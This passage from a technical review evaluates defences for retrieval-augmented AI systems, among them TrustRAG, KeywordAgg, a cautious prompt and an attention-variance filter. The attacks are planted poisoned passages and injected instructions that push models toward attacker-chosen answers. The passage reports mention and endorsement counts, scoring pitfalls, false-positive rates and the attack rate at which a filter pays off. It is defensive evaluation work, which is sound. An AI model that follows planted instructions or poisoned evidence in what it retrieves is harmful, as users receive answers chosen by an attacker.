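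Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of outputs. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks, but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, the output mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected it. By this count, TrustRAG had a net benefit of ten answers instead of zero.

The review left out 40 questions for which the attacker's answer appeared both with and without TrustRAG. When a language model judged all 100 outputs, the number endorsing the attacker's answer fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it. This larger fall suggests that TrustRAG also turned some of those 40 outputs from endorsements into mere mentions. The judge was uncertain about 9 outputs without TrustRAG and 10 with it, too few to eliminate the difference.

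The choice between counting mentions and counting endorsements matters for other defences too. KeywordAgg is a keyword-based version of RobustRAG. The "cautious prompt" only tells the model to beware of unreliable evidence. Each cell gives outputs that mention the attacker's answer, then those that endorse it according to the judge, out of 100:

| Defence | HotpotQA, one passage | HotpotQA, five passages | Natural Questions, one passage | Natural Questions, five passages |
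|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 35 | 96 / 77 | 64 / 42 | 92 / 59 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 / 34 | 91 / 58 | 42 / 20 | 82 / 47 |
| Cautious prompt | 72 / 61 | 94 / 76 | 70 / 55 | 92 / 65 |
| TrustRAG | 60 / 11 | 32 / 9 | 46 / 7 | 14 / 2 |

On Natural Questions with one planted passage, KeywordAgg's answers mention the poison less often than TrustRAG's but endorse it more often. The cautious prompt increased both mentions and endorsements when there was one planted passage, so the extra mentions don't come only from the model discussing the poison before rejecting it.

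Scoring code can affect results as much as the scoring rule. An early version of the experiment saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final output. In those first lines, the attacker's answer appeared for 23 HotpotQA outputs with one planted passage and 26 with five. Scoring the full outputs raised the counts to 60 and 91.

The even split of 20 prevented and 20 introduced answers also depends partly on how the passages were encoded. When Dahal and Xiong encoded them in two other ways, TrustRAG prevented 21 answers both times, but introduced 10 with one encoding and 12 with the other. They tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and KeywordAgg, so the exact counts may not apply to the original systems.

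They warn against summarising the four outputs in one number, such as the fall in the effect of poisoning. Without TrustRAG, poisoning raised the number of wrong-answer mentions from 17 to 60, an increase of 43. With TrustRAG, it raised the number from 29 to 60, an increase of 31. The apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from the extra mentions under clean retrieval. TrustRAG's answers to clean questions had a median length of about 170 words, which left many chances for a wrong answer to appear.

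It is still unclear whether TrustRAG keeps answers to ordinary questions correct. On 200 other clean HotpotQA questions, the judge marked 29 of its answers correct and 147 uncertain, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%.

### When false removals are cheap

A filter can wrongly remove many passages without reducing accuracy much if the remaining passages still contain the answer. Choudhary and colleagues relied on this when they set the threshold for their attention filter. They set it at the average variance of clean passage sets plus one standard deviation, which would flag about 16% of clean sets if the variances followed a bell curve.

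According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the filter's reported false-positive rates range from 5% to 45%. In the main tests, the filter could remove at most one of ten passages, so the higher rates can't be the percentage of clean passages removed in those tests. They may instead be the percentage of clean sets that lost a passage, in which case they wouldn't be comparable with the false-positive rates of most other filters.

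Choudhary and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by 4% to 6% on average. Averaging their results across five models and three datasets gives a loss of 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points, or about 5% to 6% of the original accuracy, depending on how many words per passage the filter counts. GPT-4o lost the most, at around six points. Its attention weights aren't public, so the filter used those of Mistral-7B.

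The small loss depends on the assumption that at least two passages support the correct answer. If only one of ten did, a random filter would have a 10% chance of removing it, and the attention filter would be much more likely to remove it. The assumption is less likely to hold for obscure facts and small collections.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how well the attack works without the filter. These are results for Llama 2, with the filter counting every word of a passage:

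| Test | Correct, no filter | Correct, with filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news questions), no attack | 61.0% | 56.0% | – | – |
| RealtimeQA, planted instructions | 5.8% | 60.2% | 88.2% | 5.0% |
| Natural Questions, no attack | 59.0% | 54.0% | – | – |
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 56.8% | 51.8% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

The filter restores nearly all the accuracy lost to planted instructions. PoisonedRAG seldom works on Natural Questions, and there the filter prevents about two attacker answers per 100 questions but loses five correct answers.

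On RealtimeQA, the filter costs five points on an ordinary question and gains 54.4 on an attacked one. If q is the share of questions under attack, the filter increases the total number of correct answers only when:

54.4 × q > 5.0 × (1 − q)

This requires q above 8.4%, far more than most systems are likely to face. An operator may still want the filter at a much lower attack rate, because an answer chosen by an attacker can do more harm than an ordinary mistake.
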